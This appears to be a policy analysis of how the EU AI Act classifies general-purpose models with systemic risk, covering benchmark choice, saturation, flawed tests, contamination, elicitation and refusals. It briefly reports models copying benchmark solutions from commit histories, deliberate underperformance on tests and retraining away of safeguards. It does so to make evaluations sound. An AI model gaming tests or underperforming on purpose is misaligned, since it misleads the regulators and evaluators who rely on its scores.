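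- The *level* of risk must be specific to them, meaning that the probability of harm multiplied by its severity is significantly higher than for less advanced models.
- The risk must come from capabilities that advanced models have, even if other models have them too, such as producing text. Discrimination and false information on a large scale could then count.

They would prefer a broad definition but conclude that the risk-level interpretation prevails, partly because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute, which would make little sense for ordinary text production. On that interpretation, a hazard test must show a difference between frontier models and older ones. If an older model raised a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure from 10% to 12%, and a frontier model raised it to 30%, the extra risk would be specific to the frontier model.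 If both models raised it to 30%, there would be no systemic risk in the Act's sense, however high the figure.

Older models drop out of the class as newer ones appear, which Hacker and colleagues call the "moving target problem". Hazard tests would not prevent this, because "match or exceed" compares a model with the most advanced ones whichever ability the assessor measures. A model that gives real help with a pathogen would leave the class once its rivals gave much more. Only a fixed level of dangerous ability would prevent this, and the definition contains none.

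### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

If the comparison is of general ability, a model can match the leaders and still be fairly harmless, as model P may be. Whether P belongs in the class then depends on whether high-impact capabilities are enough or the model must also present a systemic risk.

Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and pose a systemic risk to be classified as a model with systemic risk. They accept that Article 51(1) seems at first to make the capabilities enough, since a model qualifies if it meets either condition. But they argue that every model among the most advanced would then be classified this way, even one whose near-perfect guardrails prevented any systemic risk. Article 3(65) also defines systemic risk separately, and requires a significant impact that can spread at scale as well as the link to high-impact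 capabilities.

The European Commission's Guidelines instead put a model in the systemic-risk class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. Paragraph 34, on disproving those capabilities, shows only that they are necessary, and Hacker and colleagues agree with that. The disagreement is clearest in paragraph 40, which rejects arguments based on safeguards and so rules out the guardrails example. Recital 111 of the AI Act also supports the Commission's approach, since a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities".

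The Commission has the better argument on guardrails. The Act requires providers in the class to mitigate systemic risks. If good mitigation took a model out of the class, its provider would no longer have to maintain that mitigation. Safeguards can also fail, and users who can download a model's weights can often retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. Recital 110 lists the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that affect systemic risk.

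The two sides are closer than they appear on whether high-impact capabilities settle a model's classification. Paragraph 33 of the Guidelines interprets Article 52(2), which lets providers contest classification, to mean that a model with high-impact capabilities may present no systemic risk. Such capabilities are therefore not conclusive, as Hacker and colleagues say. But the provider has to make the argument, and it succeeds only "exceptionally", which would be a strange rule if the Commission had to prove systemic risk in every case. The most natural reading of the Act is that high-impact capabilities are enough for classification unless the provider shows otherwise.

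Model P is a test case for the scope of that exception. Its provider would say that P never learned the dangerous material, so there is no safeguard to remove, and that this gap is one of the model's "specific characteristics". The Commission could reply that filtering the training data is a mitigation, and that someone could retrain P on the missing texts. Paragraph 40 does not distinguish filtering from other mitigations. The provider's argument seems the better one if retraining P would take serious expertise and money, and weak if a few days of work would be enough. If the comparison were based on hazardous ability, P's provider would not need the exception, because P would lack high-impact capabilities.

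### How well general scores predict hazardous ability

The choice of basis would rarely matter if general and hazardous ability always rose together. The evidence that they do is weaker than implied by Recital 111, under which benchmarks should be strong predictors of both generality and systemic risk.

Work by Ren and others in 2024, which Prandi and colleagues cite, suggested that models' scores on safety benchmarks often reflect their general capability and scale rather than deliberate safety work, a pattern called "safetywashing". This implies that many supposedly separate tests measure much the same thing as general ones. But a high score on a safety benchmark usually means good behaviour, such as truthful answers, and a correlation between capability and good behaviour does not establish that more capable models are also better at making weapons.

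Prandi and colleagues instead studied how much of the Code's list common benchmarks cover. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with the capabilities and tendencies in the Code that it tests. They linked those labels to the four systemic risks. The table compares all the questions linked to each risk with those that test the abilities central to it.

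| Risk in the Code | Questions linked to it | Questions on the central abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 17 on abilities relevant to such weapons |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 16 on autonomy or self-reasoning, and none on evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research |

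The first column of figures overstates the benchmarks' coverage. Most of the questions linked to manipulation concern false answers or social bias, and most of those linked to loss of control come from exams on ethical theory. The second column is more informative, but its smallest figures are uncertain. Prandi and colleagues checked Gemini's labels against 597 questions labelled by experts and found that about 78% of the capability labels it assigned were correct. A few mistakes could considerably change a count of 17.

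The study has other limits as evidence about classification. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks because they considered them less relevant to safety. But writing and repairing software takes skills similar to those needed to find its vulnerabilities, so a good general comparison would cover cyber ability better than these six benchmarks do. Prandi and colleagues also counted 115,700 questions from MMLU, whose test set has only about 14,000. The rest are probably practice questions distributed with the test, which would distort the totals.

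Most importantly, the study measures which topics the tests cover, not whether their scores predict hazardous ability. A good chemistry exam with no questions on nerve agents could still predict who would be good at making them. To find out whether general tests do this, researchers would have to run general and hazard tests on the same models and compare the results.

Even a strong correlation might be of little use in a dispute. Correlation runs from 0, for no linear relationship, to 1, for a perfect one. Suppose general and hazard scores have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, old and new. Disputes will mostly concern models near the frontier, whose general scores differ much less, say by a quarter as much. If the scatter around the trend stays the same, the correlation among those models is only about 0.46:

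0.9 × 0.25 ÷ √((0.9 × 0.25)² + (1 − 0.9²)) ≈ 0.46

A general score would then distinguish a weak model's hazardous ability from a leading model's, but it would be a poor guide to which of two strong models was more dangerous.

The relationship between general and hazardous ability can also change over time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that cyber ability was ahead of earlier trends, while indices of general ability stayed on trend. Growth rates on different scales are hard to compare, so this does not prove that the relationship has changed. But it does suggest that assessors should check whether a relationship measured on one year's models still holds for the next year's.

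The evidence supports a general comparison that includes the domains closest to the hazards. Programming, long tasks on a computer and laboratory biology are all general abilities, and each is relevant to at least one risk in the Code. Models P and Q would still be difficult cases, but a comparison that included these domains would be less likely to miss Q than one based on translation, law and school mathematics.

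### Testing in two tiers

Full hazard testing of every model would take too much skilled labor. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, and the teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 compute threshold within a few years. If there were 200, evaluating each model once for each of the four risks, at 20 days each, would take a single team 16,000 working days, or about 70 years.

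Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a way to limit the cost. This external study for the Joint Research Centre does not represent the Commission's position, and it relies on the third draft of the Code, not the final text. The plan has two tiers:

1. All general-purpose models take a fairly cheap set of general benchmarks, together with efficient tests for signs of harmful manipulation and loss of control, for example in simulated conversations with users.
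2. Models above a capability threshold go on to targeted tests for risks such as weapons and cyber offence. So do models intended for high-risk settings, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, whatever their general ability.

A group of experts from several disciplines would set the threshold and decide what counts as a warning sign. Models below the threshold with no warning signs would generally need no further tests.

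Vanschoren argues for hazard tests because a model below the frontier may still help with nuclear attacks or cyberattacks. But the first-tier tests in the plan cover manipulation and loss of control, and would not reveal those abilities. If the threshold were 70, Model Q, with a general score of 60, would not be tested beyond the first tier unless its provider intended it for a high-risk setting. Adding a short set of cyber and biology questions to the first tier would reduce the problem with little extra testing.

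The study also combines its two kinds of evidence in a "dual-trigger" framework, under which a model could be in the class on the basis of a "combination" of high general capability and demonstrated harmful tendencies. Vanschoren does not say clearly whether either one alone is enough. If so, P and Q are both in the class, but if a model needs both, neither P nor Q is. Requiring both would also let a frontier model avoid the class by behaving well, which paragraph 40 of the Guidelines is meant to prevent.

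Many available safety benchmarks do not measure what a finding of parity requires. AI Luminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers, and Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time. But Article 3(64) compares capabilities, and a model that always refuses may still have the knowledge to answer. A proper comparison needs tests of what a model can do when its safeguards do not hide its ability.

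Vanschoren considers the hazard tests for cybersecurity quite mature and those for manipulation and loss of control still early. For loss of control he cites the research organisation METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that a model can complete on its own half the time. The time horizon mostly measures general ability, so an assessor who counted it as both a general test and a hazard test would be using the same evidence twice.

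The closest precedent in the EU's texts for comparing hazards between two models is in the Code itself, which lets a provider skip some duties if it shows that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The provider must show that its model scores at most negligibly higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and that no new scenario or known design difference would materially raise the risk. Each risk is compared separately, so a low score on biology cannot offset a high one on cyber offence. The provider must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes only for the provider's own models and those it has full access to.

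The Commission could use the same method to compare a candidate's hazardous abilities with those of a leading model, if it had the leader's results. If a model like Q, which trails the leaders in general ability, matched the leading model on cyber offence, that would then be evidence for designating it.

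## Choosing benchmarks that still separate the leading models

A comparison of abilities needs tests on which stronger models visibly beat weaker ones, and fewer public tests do that each year. The JRC proposal has the most detailed advice on choosing them. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, set five conditions for a benchmark:

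- *Accepted*: researchers and developers already rely on it. More than 100 citations would be one sign, and companies using it to compare frontier models would be another.
- *General*: it measures general capability, or adds a skill that the other chosen tests miss.
- *Unsaturated*: leading models do not yet score so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates them. A benchmark counts as saturated once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its natural ceiling, which is 100% for a test scored by accuracy.
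- *Public*: providers can get every question in a convenient format and run the test themselves.
- *Affordable*: as a rough guide, a run costs no more than $1,000 and takes one skilled person no more than three days. For a more expensive test, the regulator would name a fixed subset of the questions.

The conditions conflict because a benchmark needs time to collect 100 citations, and the longer its questions are public, the more likely they are to end up in training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues also admit that signs of acceptance are arbitrary and open to cherry-picking, so they would let the regulator make the final decision.

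### Where the six suggested benchmarks stand

The proposal names six benchmarks that could make up the first set. Vals AI's archived leaderboards give scores as of 1 September 2026 for two of them, *MMLU Pro* and *SWE-bench Verified*. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, publishes scores for a third in its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The scores for MATH level 5 and HumanEval are from 2025 and probably understate what current models can do.

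| Benchmark | Content | Three best scores (%) | Saturated under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | About 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects | 92.4, 91.6, 91.5 | No |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 graduate-level science questions | 96.3, 96.1, 95.3 | No |
| MATH level 5 | 1,324 hard competition problems | 98.1, 98.1, 97.9 | No, but close |
| HumanEval | Short programming exercises | 97.0, 95.1, 93.9 | No |
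| SWE-bench Verified | 500 faults in real software | 97.0, 96.4, 96.2 | No |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering tasks | No current ranking found in public use | Unclear |

Under the rule, none of the first five is saturated, but people who work with these tests disagree. Vals AI has archived both of its benchmarks as saturated and no longer runs them on new models. This makes it harder in practice to establish parity, because a retired test soon has no scores for the latest leading models. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe HumanEval as "simple but not saturated" but concede that it may no longer distinguish frontier models.

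The rule is also much stricter for short tests. GPQA Diamond would count as saturated only if three models each missed at most one of its 198 questions. For SWE-bench Verified, the proposal recommends using a 50-task subset to save money, and all three models would need a perfect score for it to count as saturated.

A benchmark can stop being useful long before its scores reach 99%. In Vals AI's runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 86.5% on MMLU-Pro and its much later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the same two models scored 69.0% and 96.2%. An assessor who looked only at MMLU-Pro would conclude that the older model was nearly as good. It would be better to judge a benchmark by whether it still separates models that other evidence shows to be far apart than by how close its scores are to 100%.

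Two of the three best scores on GPQA Diamond belong to GPT-6 Astra in different settings, so the top three cover only two models. Safeguards can also distort the scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's model scored 93.2% when an older Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures.

The case for using only 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified has also weakened. At Vals AI's reported cost per task, all 500 tasks cost about $645 for Claude Opus 5 and about $1,025 for Claude Fable 5. The cost also depends heavily on the software around the model. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard from Princeton's HAL team, lists a run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 50-task version at about $464, before discounts for reused text, while the same model's full run costs about $405 by Vals AI's figures.

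### How a ceiling produces false parity

Suppose a reference model gets 98% of a test's questions right and a candidate gets 94%. The candidate makes three times as many mistakes, although the scores are only four points apart. Odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, are useful because they work across the whole range of scores. The reference has odds of 98 ÷ 2 = 49 and the candidate has 94 ÷ 6 ≈ 15.7, so the reference's odds are about 3.1 times as high.

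On a harder test, where the reference gets only half the questions right, its odds of a correct answer are 1. If the candidate's odds are still 3.1 times lower, it scores about 24%. The gap is 26 points, although neither model has changed. This assumes that harder questions reduce both models' odds by the same factor, a common simplification in test theory that is only roughly true of real models.

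Flawed questions make the difference even harder to see. If 5% of the questions on the easier test have wrong answer keys and nobody can score on them, both models lose 5% of their marks.

| Test | Reference (%) | Candidate (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, all questions sound | 98 | 94 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Easy, 5% of questions flawed | 93.1 | 89.3 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Hard, all questions sound | 50 | 24 | 26 | 3.1 |

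An assessor who knows about the flawed 5% can divide both scores by 0.95 and recover the true ratio. To an assessor who doesn't, higher scores seem possible. The saturation rule also never applies, since even a perfect model scores 95%. Hobbhahn and colleagues foresee this and let the regulator lower a benchmark's "effective ceiling". Whether MMLU-Pro is saturated at 92% therefore depends on how many answers in its answer key are wrong.

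Published error rates need careful reading before anyone uses them to set a benchmark's score ceiling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an error rate of 42% for GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. But the chart behind the figure plots precision among 50 flagged items, which most likely means that 21 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. Those 21 would be under 2% of the test's 1,319 questions. A regulator who applied the 42% to the whole test would set the ceiling at 58%, far below what ordinary models score.

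Converting scores to odds does not help a saturated test separate models. On GPQA Diamond, Astra scored 96.3% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3%, a difference of two questions that sampling error could easily explain. Converting those scores to odds of about 26 and 20 makes the gap look like a clear lead.

### The SWE-bench audits

The best evidence on flawed questions comes from software engineering. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from bugs that volunteers reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. The model gets the bug report and the old code, and its fix counts if it passes tests that the model wasn't shown.

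OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks:

- 35.5% had tests that were too strict and rejected working repairs. One test imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned.
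- 18.8% had tests that checked for things the description did not ask for. In one case the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the description covered only one.
- 5.1% had other flaws.

If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the effective ceiling would be 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%, consistent with that ceiling. Just over six months later, Claude Opus 5 had passed 485 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's runs, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. OpenAI called the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and some may only have been difficult. A strong model might guess what the hidden tests require from the style of the surrounding code, or remember the original fix. Regulators therefore can't rely on the audit to set a ceiling.

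Estimates of the benchmark's error rate also differ. *SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, labels the benchmark "Flawed" but gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%, while OpenAI's audit found at least 16%. Even when the tests are sound, maintainers may reject a repair that passes them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that this was often the case when four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed repairs by models including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

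OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited its 731 public tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents, with a final human check, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set), while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Independent evidence is useful because OpenAI competes on these leaderboards. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

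Some of the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro raise scores. Tests that check too little let incomplete repairs pass, and the engineers found this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. The best score was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so the leading model passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests could explain about 69 of those. At least 36 others had tests or instructions that should have made them hard to pass, so the model probably relied partly on memory or good guessing.

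### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. This is hard to avoid for SWE-bench, because AI developers train on the open-source projects its tasks come from.

The first is to ask the model for the answer. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach as it went, while another model judged how much they recalled. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. Given little more than one task's ID number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new username-checking rule from that task's fix. This method can show that a model has seen a task, but not how much that raised its score, and a model that fails to recite an answer may still have learned from it.

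Researchers can measure contamination more directly by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and comparing each model's scores on the old and new sets. When a team at Scale AI did this for GSM8K in 2024, some models scored up to about eight percentage points lower on the new questions, while many of the leading ones showed little drop. But the new questions may be slightly harder by accident. If every model's score drops by a similar amount, difficulty is the likelier cause, whereas an unusually large drop for one model suggests contamination.

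The third method uses only questions written after the model's training ended. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps collecting new problems from programming contests. The method works only if the tester knows when training and any later fine-tuning ended, and usually only the provider knows that.

The size of the effect on SWE-bench Verified is uncertain, but it could matter for a parity finding. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on release notes for a later version of the software. If it solved all 31 from memory, that would have added 6.2 percentage points to its score, slightly more than the field's gain of 6.0 points in the preceding six months. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses.

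Equal contamination in both models would partly cancel out in a comparison. Unequal contamination can bias the result in either direction. A candidate that has memorised more than the reference appears to match it when it does not, and its provider has good reason to point this out. The provider can also search its own training data for the questions, which outsiders cannot easily do. But reporting contamination would mean admitting to the Commission that its advertised scores were inflated.

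Looking up answers during the test is a separate problem with similar effects. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes to the code. Epoch AI deletes the later commits and cuts off network access before it runs SWE-bench Verified. An assessor should check that both steps were taken before relying on a published score.

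### How quickly hard tests wear out

In July 2025, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that can take specialists weeks to solve. The best model solved about 5% at first. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six that autumn, or 13%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The 2026 score comes from a corrected set of 43 problems, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the corrections cannot explain a rise that large. Under the JRC proposal's rule, the test would still count as unsaturated, because one wrong answer out of 43 lowers the score by 2.3 points.

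Other tests have followed a similar course. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, rose from a few per cent at its release in March 2025 to more than 50% by December. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. GPQA Diamond lasted longer, with scores in a comparison by Epoch AI rising from 35% for Claude 2 (July 2023) to 87% for Grok 4 (July 2025).

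Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, thresholds and test procedures every six months. That is about right for replacing tests that no longer separate the leading models, provided reviewers consider likely future scores as well as current ones. In late 2025, when the top score on Tier 4 was 13%, any reviewer would have kept it and expected it to stay useful for years. Frequent reviews also make planning harder for providers. If a provider forecasts its scores before a long training run, the Commission may have dropped the test by the time the model is finished.

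If the Commission puts benchmarks into a delegated act, Article 97 of the AI Act gives the European Parliament and the Council three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Drafting and expert consultation come before that, so a list revised every six months this way could be out of date by the time it took effect. The Commission could instead use the delegated act to set the selection criteria and the domains, and name the current tests in guidelines, which it can change quickly.

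*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that benchmark saturation and turnover leave providers without legal certainty. It suggests a compatible approach with fixed categories, such as long-context reasoning and advanced software engineering, filled with tests that are not yet saturated. The proposal concerns models that a company modifies, but the idea also applies here. Providers would know in advance which abilities count, though not the exact questions.

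### Hidden tests and self-assessment

Much of the field is moving towards keeping benchmark questions secret, which is the obvious defence against contamination. OpenAI asks for more privately written benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis now runs several private tests, including one that checks whether maintainers of real projects would accept a model's code.

Secret benchmarks are awkward under the AI Act, because a provider has to classify its own model and supply the evidence if it disputes the presumption. It cannot do either with a test it has never seen. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore want providers to have access to every question, and not only through an online interface. They also suggest that the regulator could keep hidden test sets or offer hidden benchmarks through such an interface, but they do not say how these would fit with the tests available to providers.

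Providers could assess their own models on public tests, with hidden tests of the same kind used to check the results. A model that scores much higher on the public tests has probably seen the questions, while a much lower score may mean that the provider trained it to fail them. Hobbhahn and colleagues worry about the second case because a low score could keep a model out of the class. The Commission would first need to try both versions on several models to make sure they are equally difficult.

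A provider would object that it cannot challenge a score without seeing the questions. The SWE-bench audits make this a strong objection, because engineers found the flaws only by reading the tasks and the tests. The Commission could answer it by publishing each hidden set once it is retired, or by showing the disputed questions to the provider during the case. Early disclosure does less harm than it used to, since hard tests now stop being useful in a year or so. But experts have to spend a lot of time writing each new set of research-level problems.

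Hidden questions also leak when evaluators use them. The Commission's power to have logging switched off does not help when it uses a reference model as an ordinary paying customer, so each comparison sends the questions to a competitor's servers without that protection.

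## Elicitation: how much effort must go into drawing out performance

In a trial ranking of 33 models, Hobbhahn and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 an overall score of −2.66, below Llama 2 7B at −1.75. This order is plainly wrong, because R1 was a leading reasoning model in early 2025 and Llama 2 7B was a small model from 2023. The error came from the test setup. R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, and in these runs it constantly ran out of tokens before submitting anything.

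Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance in a test, through prompts, tools, the software around the model and sometimes extra training. If testers do it badly, a low score may reflect the test more than the model. R1's results strongly suggest this happened. It got 7.1% on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options and guessing would get about 25%. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, got 55.1% in the same table and 1.83 overall. Hobbhahn and colleagues drew their illustrative line for high-impact capabilities at GPT-4o's score of 0.99, so faulty testing probably put R1 below that line when it belonged above it. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, may have had the same problem, since it got less than 3% on three tests and 80.5% on the fourth. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the table only as a demonstration and warn that it may contain more such cases.

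An assessor following the proposed procedure might never have noticed R1's strange GPQA result. To save money, a provider would run MMLU-Pro first and stop if the model scored below an illustrative 65%. R1 scored 49.9%, so testing would have ended before GPQA. The robustness check would not have caught the fault either. It added random noise to the scores, with a standard deviation of up to 10 percentage points, and the ranking changed only slightly. But a broken setup can lower one model's score by 48 points and leave another's unchanged, as seems to have happened with R1 and V3 on GPQA.

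The proposal's three days per benchmark are far fewer than the Code of Practice's 20 working days for most evaluations, largely because the two have different purposes. Hobbhahn and colleagues say they "merely need to find relative capability differences", whereas evaluators working under the Code need to know the most a dangerous model can do. The Code's requirements also apply only to signatories whose models are already in the class, so they are only guidance in a dispute about classification. The relative approach takes less work, but it is accurate only if the test understates both models' capabilities by about the same amount.

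### Prompts and attempts

For the four question-and-answer tests, the JRC protocol gives the model no worked examples, lets it reason before answering and sets the temperature to 1. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and a value of 1 leaves its probabilities unchanged. The provider runs MMLU-Pro once and averages three runs each for GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval.

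A fixed recipe like this is easy to repeat and gives a provider little room to choose a prompt that suits its case. But it doesn't specify a limit on answer length, the setting that ruined R1's scores. The regulator would have to set one, or at least require the provider to report how many answers were cut off.

The recipe also produces lower scores than developers get when they try hard. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that most of the best MMLU-Pro results came from elaborate setups, such as putting 32 worked examples in the prompt and taking the best of eight attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' reported practices with the Code, lists pass@5 scores among the methods reported for weapons-related tests. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

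Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in a set on any attempt, and its attempts are independent. Its average score over three runs will be about 30%, but its pass@5 score, the share of tasks it solves at least once in five attempts, will be about 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. An assessor who compared one model's average with another's pass@5 would therefore find a gap of about 53 percentage points even if the models were identical.

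Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's Code has no fixed recipe. Signatories must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and keeps the risk of underestimating the model to a minimum, for example by adapting prompts, tools, rate limits and test-time compute, or by fine-tuning. At the least, they must match two things:

- the elicitation abilities of the malicious actors in the risk scenario;
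- the context in which people will use the model, including equivalent scaffolding and tools.

Matching the elicitation effort of malicious actors makes sense for comparing hazardous abilities. For comparing general ability, the expected context of use is the better guide because it reflects what customers will get from the model.

### Tools and scaffolding

Longer tasks, such as repairing software, need a harness (or scaffold), the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. For these tests the JRC protocol requires separate tools for entering commands into a computer, running Python code and making targeted edits to files. Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted a setup that every developer could reasonably provide and that was neither too specific to one benchmark nor "terribly underelicited". They suggest that the regulator could supply the whole setup in Inspect, an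 open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, but note that Inspect's basic agent lacks robust editing tools.

Measurements differ on how much the harness matters. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by one member of METR's staff, compares the coding harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models with METR's default harnesses. The comparison measured the length of task that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete. One of the defaults, ReAct, lets the model act, see the result and act again. Another, Triframe, consults an advising sub-agent before each action. Neither company's harness outperformed METR's defaults. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critical forum post, a commenter writing on METR's behalf adds that METR had earlier tested other harnesses from the research literature.

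Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) uses Princeton's HAL leaderboards to compare scores from a generic harness with scores from one built for the particular benchmark. The benchmark-specific harness did better in 34 of 36 comparisons, mostly by 20 to 50 percentage points. The exact sizes of these gaps deserve little weight, because the site has no known affiliation and the analysis had no obvious outside review. Leaderboard entries are also not a controlled experiment, and a generic harness may lose points for trivial reasons, such as submitting answers in the wrong format.

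The two findings are compatible because METR compared specialised products with general harnesses that its staff had carefully developed, whereas a generic harness on a leaderboard may suit the task poorly. Together, the findings suggest that replacing a poor harness with a competent one improves performance a lot and that further refinement adds much less, although METR checked only two models. This supports the JRC's modest requirements, provided someone confirms that the simple harness works properly with the candidate.

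Annex XIII's point on capabilities includes the tools a model can use. This partly answers an objection a provider could raise, that a good harness adds ability and the Act classifies models, not the software around them. The objection is sound for a harness that contains hints about a benchmark's tasks, since the score then includes the engineers' knowledge. A harness that works unchanged on many benchmarks avoids this problem. If a company sells its model mainly inside its own coding agent, an assessor should also test the model there, as the Code's standard on context of use suggests.

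### Fine-tuning

A model may have the ability to solve a problem but fail because it has never learned to call tools in the format the harness requires. Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, might fix that with a modest number of examples. The Code lists fine-tuning as one means of elicitation. The JRC protocol has no fine-tuning step and only bars providers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score.

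It is hard to separate drawing out an ability from teaching a new one. If an assessor trains a model on 100,000 solved chemistry problems and its chemistry score rises, this mainly shows that the model can learn chemistry. If training on 200 correctly formatted answers on unrelated subjects raises the same score by 20 points, the model almost certainly had the knowledge already. A sensible rule would therefore allow only a small amount of training, exclude material on the tested subject, and require testing on new questions.

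Fine-tuning also lets the provider argue that a version modified by the AI Office's contractors is a different model. Under paragraph 23 of the European Commission's Guidelines, "different considerations apply" if someone other than the provider modifies a model. The Commission could reply that the fine-tuned version is only evidence of capabilities the original model already had. That reply is convincing if the training was light, but much less so if it took weeks.

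Outsiders usually cannot fine-tune the reference model in the same way, because its developer keeps the weights. Fine-tuning only the candidate would bias the comparison towards finding parity. Fine-tuning is therefore best used to check whether a suspiciously low score is genuine, and the fine-tuned score should not go directly into the comparison.

### Refusals and versions without safeguards

Many models refuse questions that look dangerous, and ordinary benchmarks contain such questions. Claude Fable 5 scored 55.6% on GPQA Diamond when refusals counted as failures and 93.2% when an older Claude model answered the refused questions. The older model's answers account for the whole difference, about 74 of the 198 questions, so neither score measures what Fable 5 can do.

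The choice matters most when a model like this is the reference. If the assessor uses the 55.6% score, a mediocre candidate could match the frontier in science. If the assessor leaves out the refused questions, the test covers fewer biology and chemistry topics and may become easier. The cleanest solution is to test a version that the provider has not trained to refuse, often called a "helpful-only" version.

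Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires signatories to give their evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The teams must also have enough engineering support to find bugs or refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". The JRC protocol does not address refusals, an omission that mattered less for the models in its table than it does for models with strict filters.

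Paragraph 40 of the Guidelines does not directly settle whether refusals count as a lack of capability. It rejects mitigations as a reason to exclude a model, but it addresses providers who concede that their model has high-impact capabilities and argue that it is safe anyway. A provider could instead say that its model lacks those capabilities because it refuses to use them. If that argument worked, any provider could get around paragraph 40 by citing the low scores its safeguards cause. The better reading is that a model can have a capability it refuses to use.

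The leading models' scores should be corrected for refusals as well as the candidate's. The definition compares a candidate with capabilities "recorded" in the leading models, and the published record of those models may include refusals. Without the correction, the leaders' own safety work would lower the frontier and pull weaker models into the class. Some mitigations do remove an ability, as filtering the training data may have done to model P in the earlier example. The effort needed to restore the ability is again the best guide to how much a mitigation has removed. By that measure, a learned refusal removes very little, because light training can often undo it.

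Anthropic has released one model in two versions with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If both come from the same pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model. An assessor should therefore measure capability on the version with fewer safeguards, and the provider could not avoid classification by citing the other version's lower scores. The less guarded version should also be used when the pair is the reference for judging another model. But if a developer offers that version only to selected customers, a competitor contesting its own classification may be able to test only the more guarded one. Refusals would then make the frontier look lower than it is, which would weaken the competitor's case by making its own model look closer to the leaders.

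### Who runs the test

Hobbhahn and colleagues want the procedure specified in detail because they expect providers to run the benchmarks if the regulator makes the method public. Providers know their models best and can usually elicit better performance from them than anyone else can, but they have a reason not to if a high score brings extra duties.

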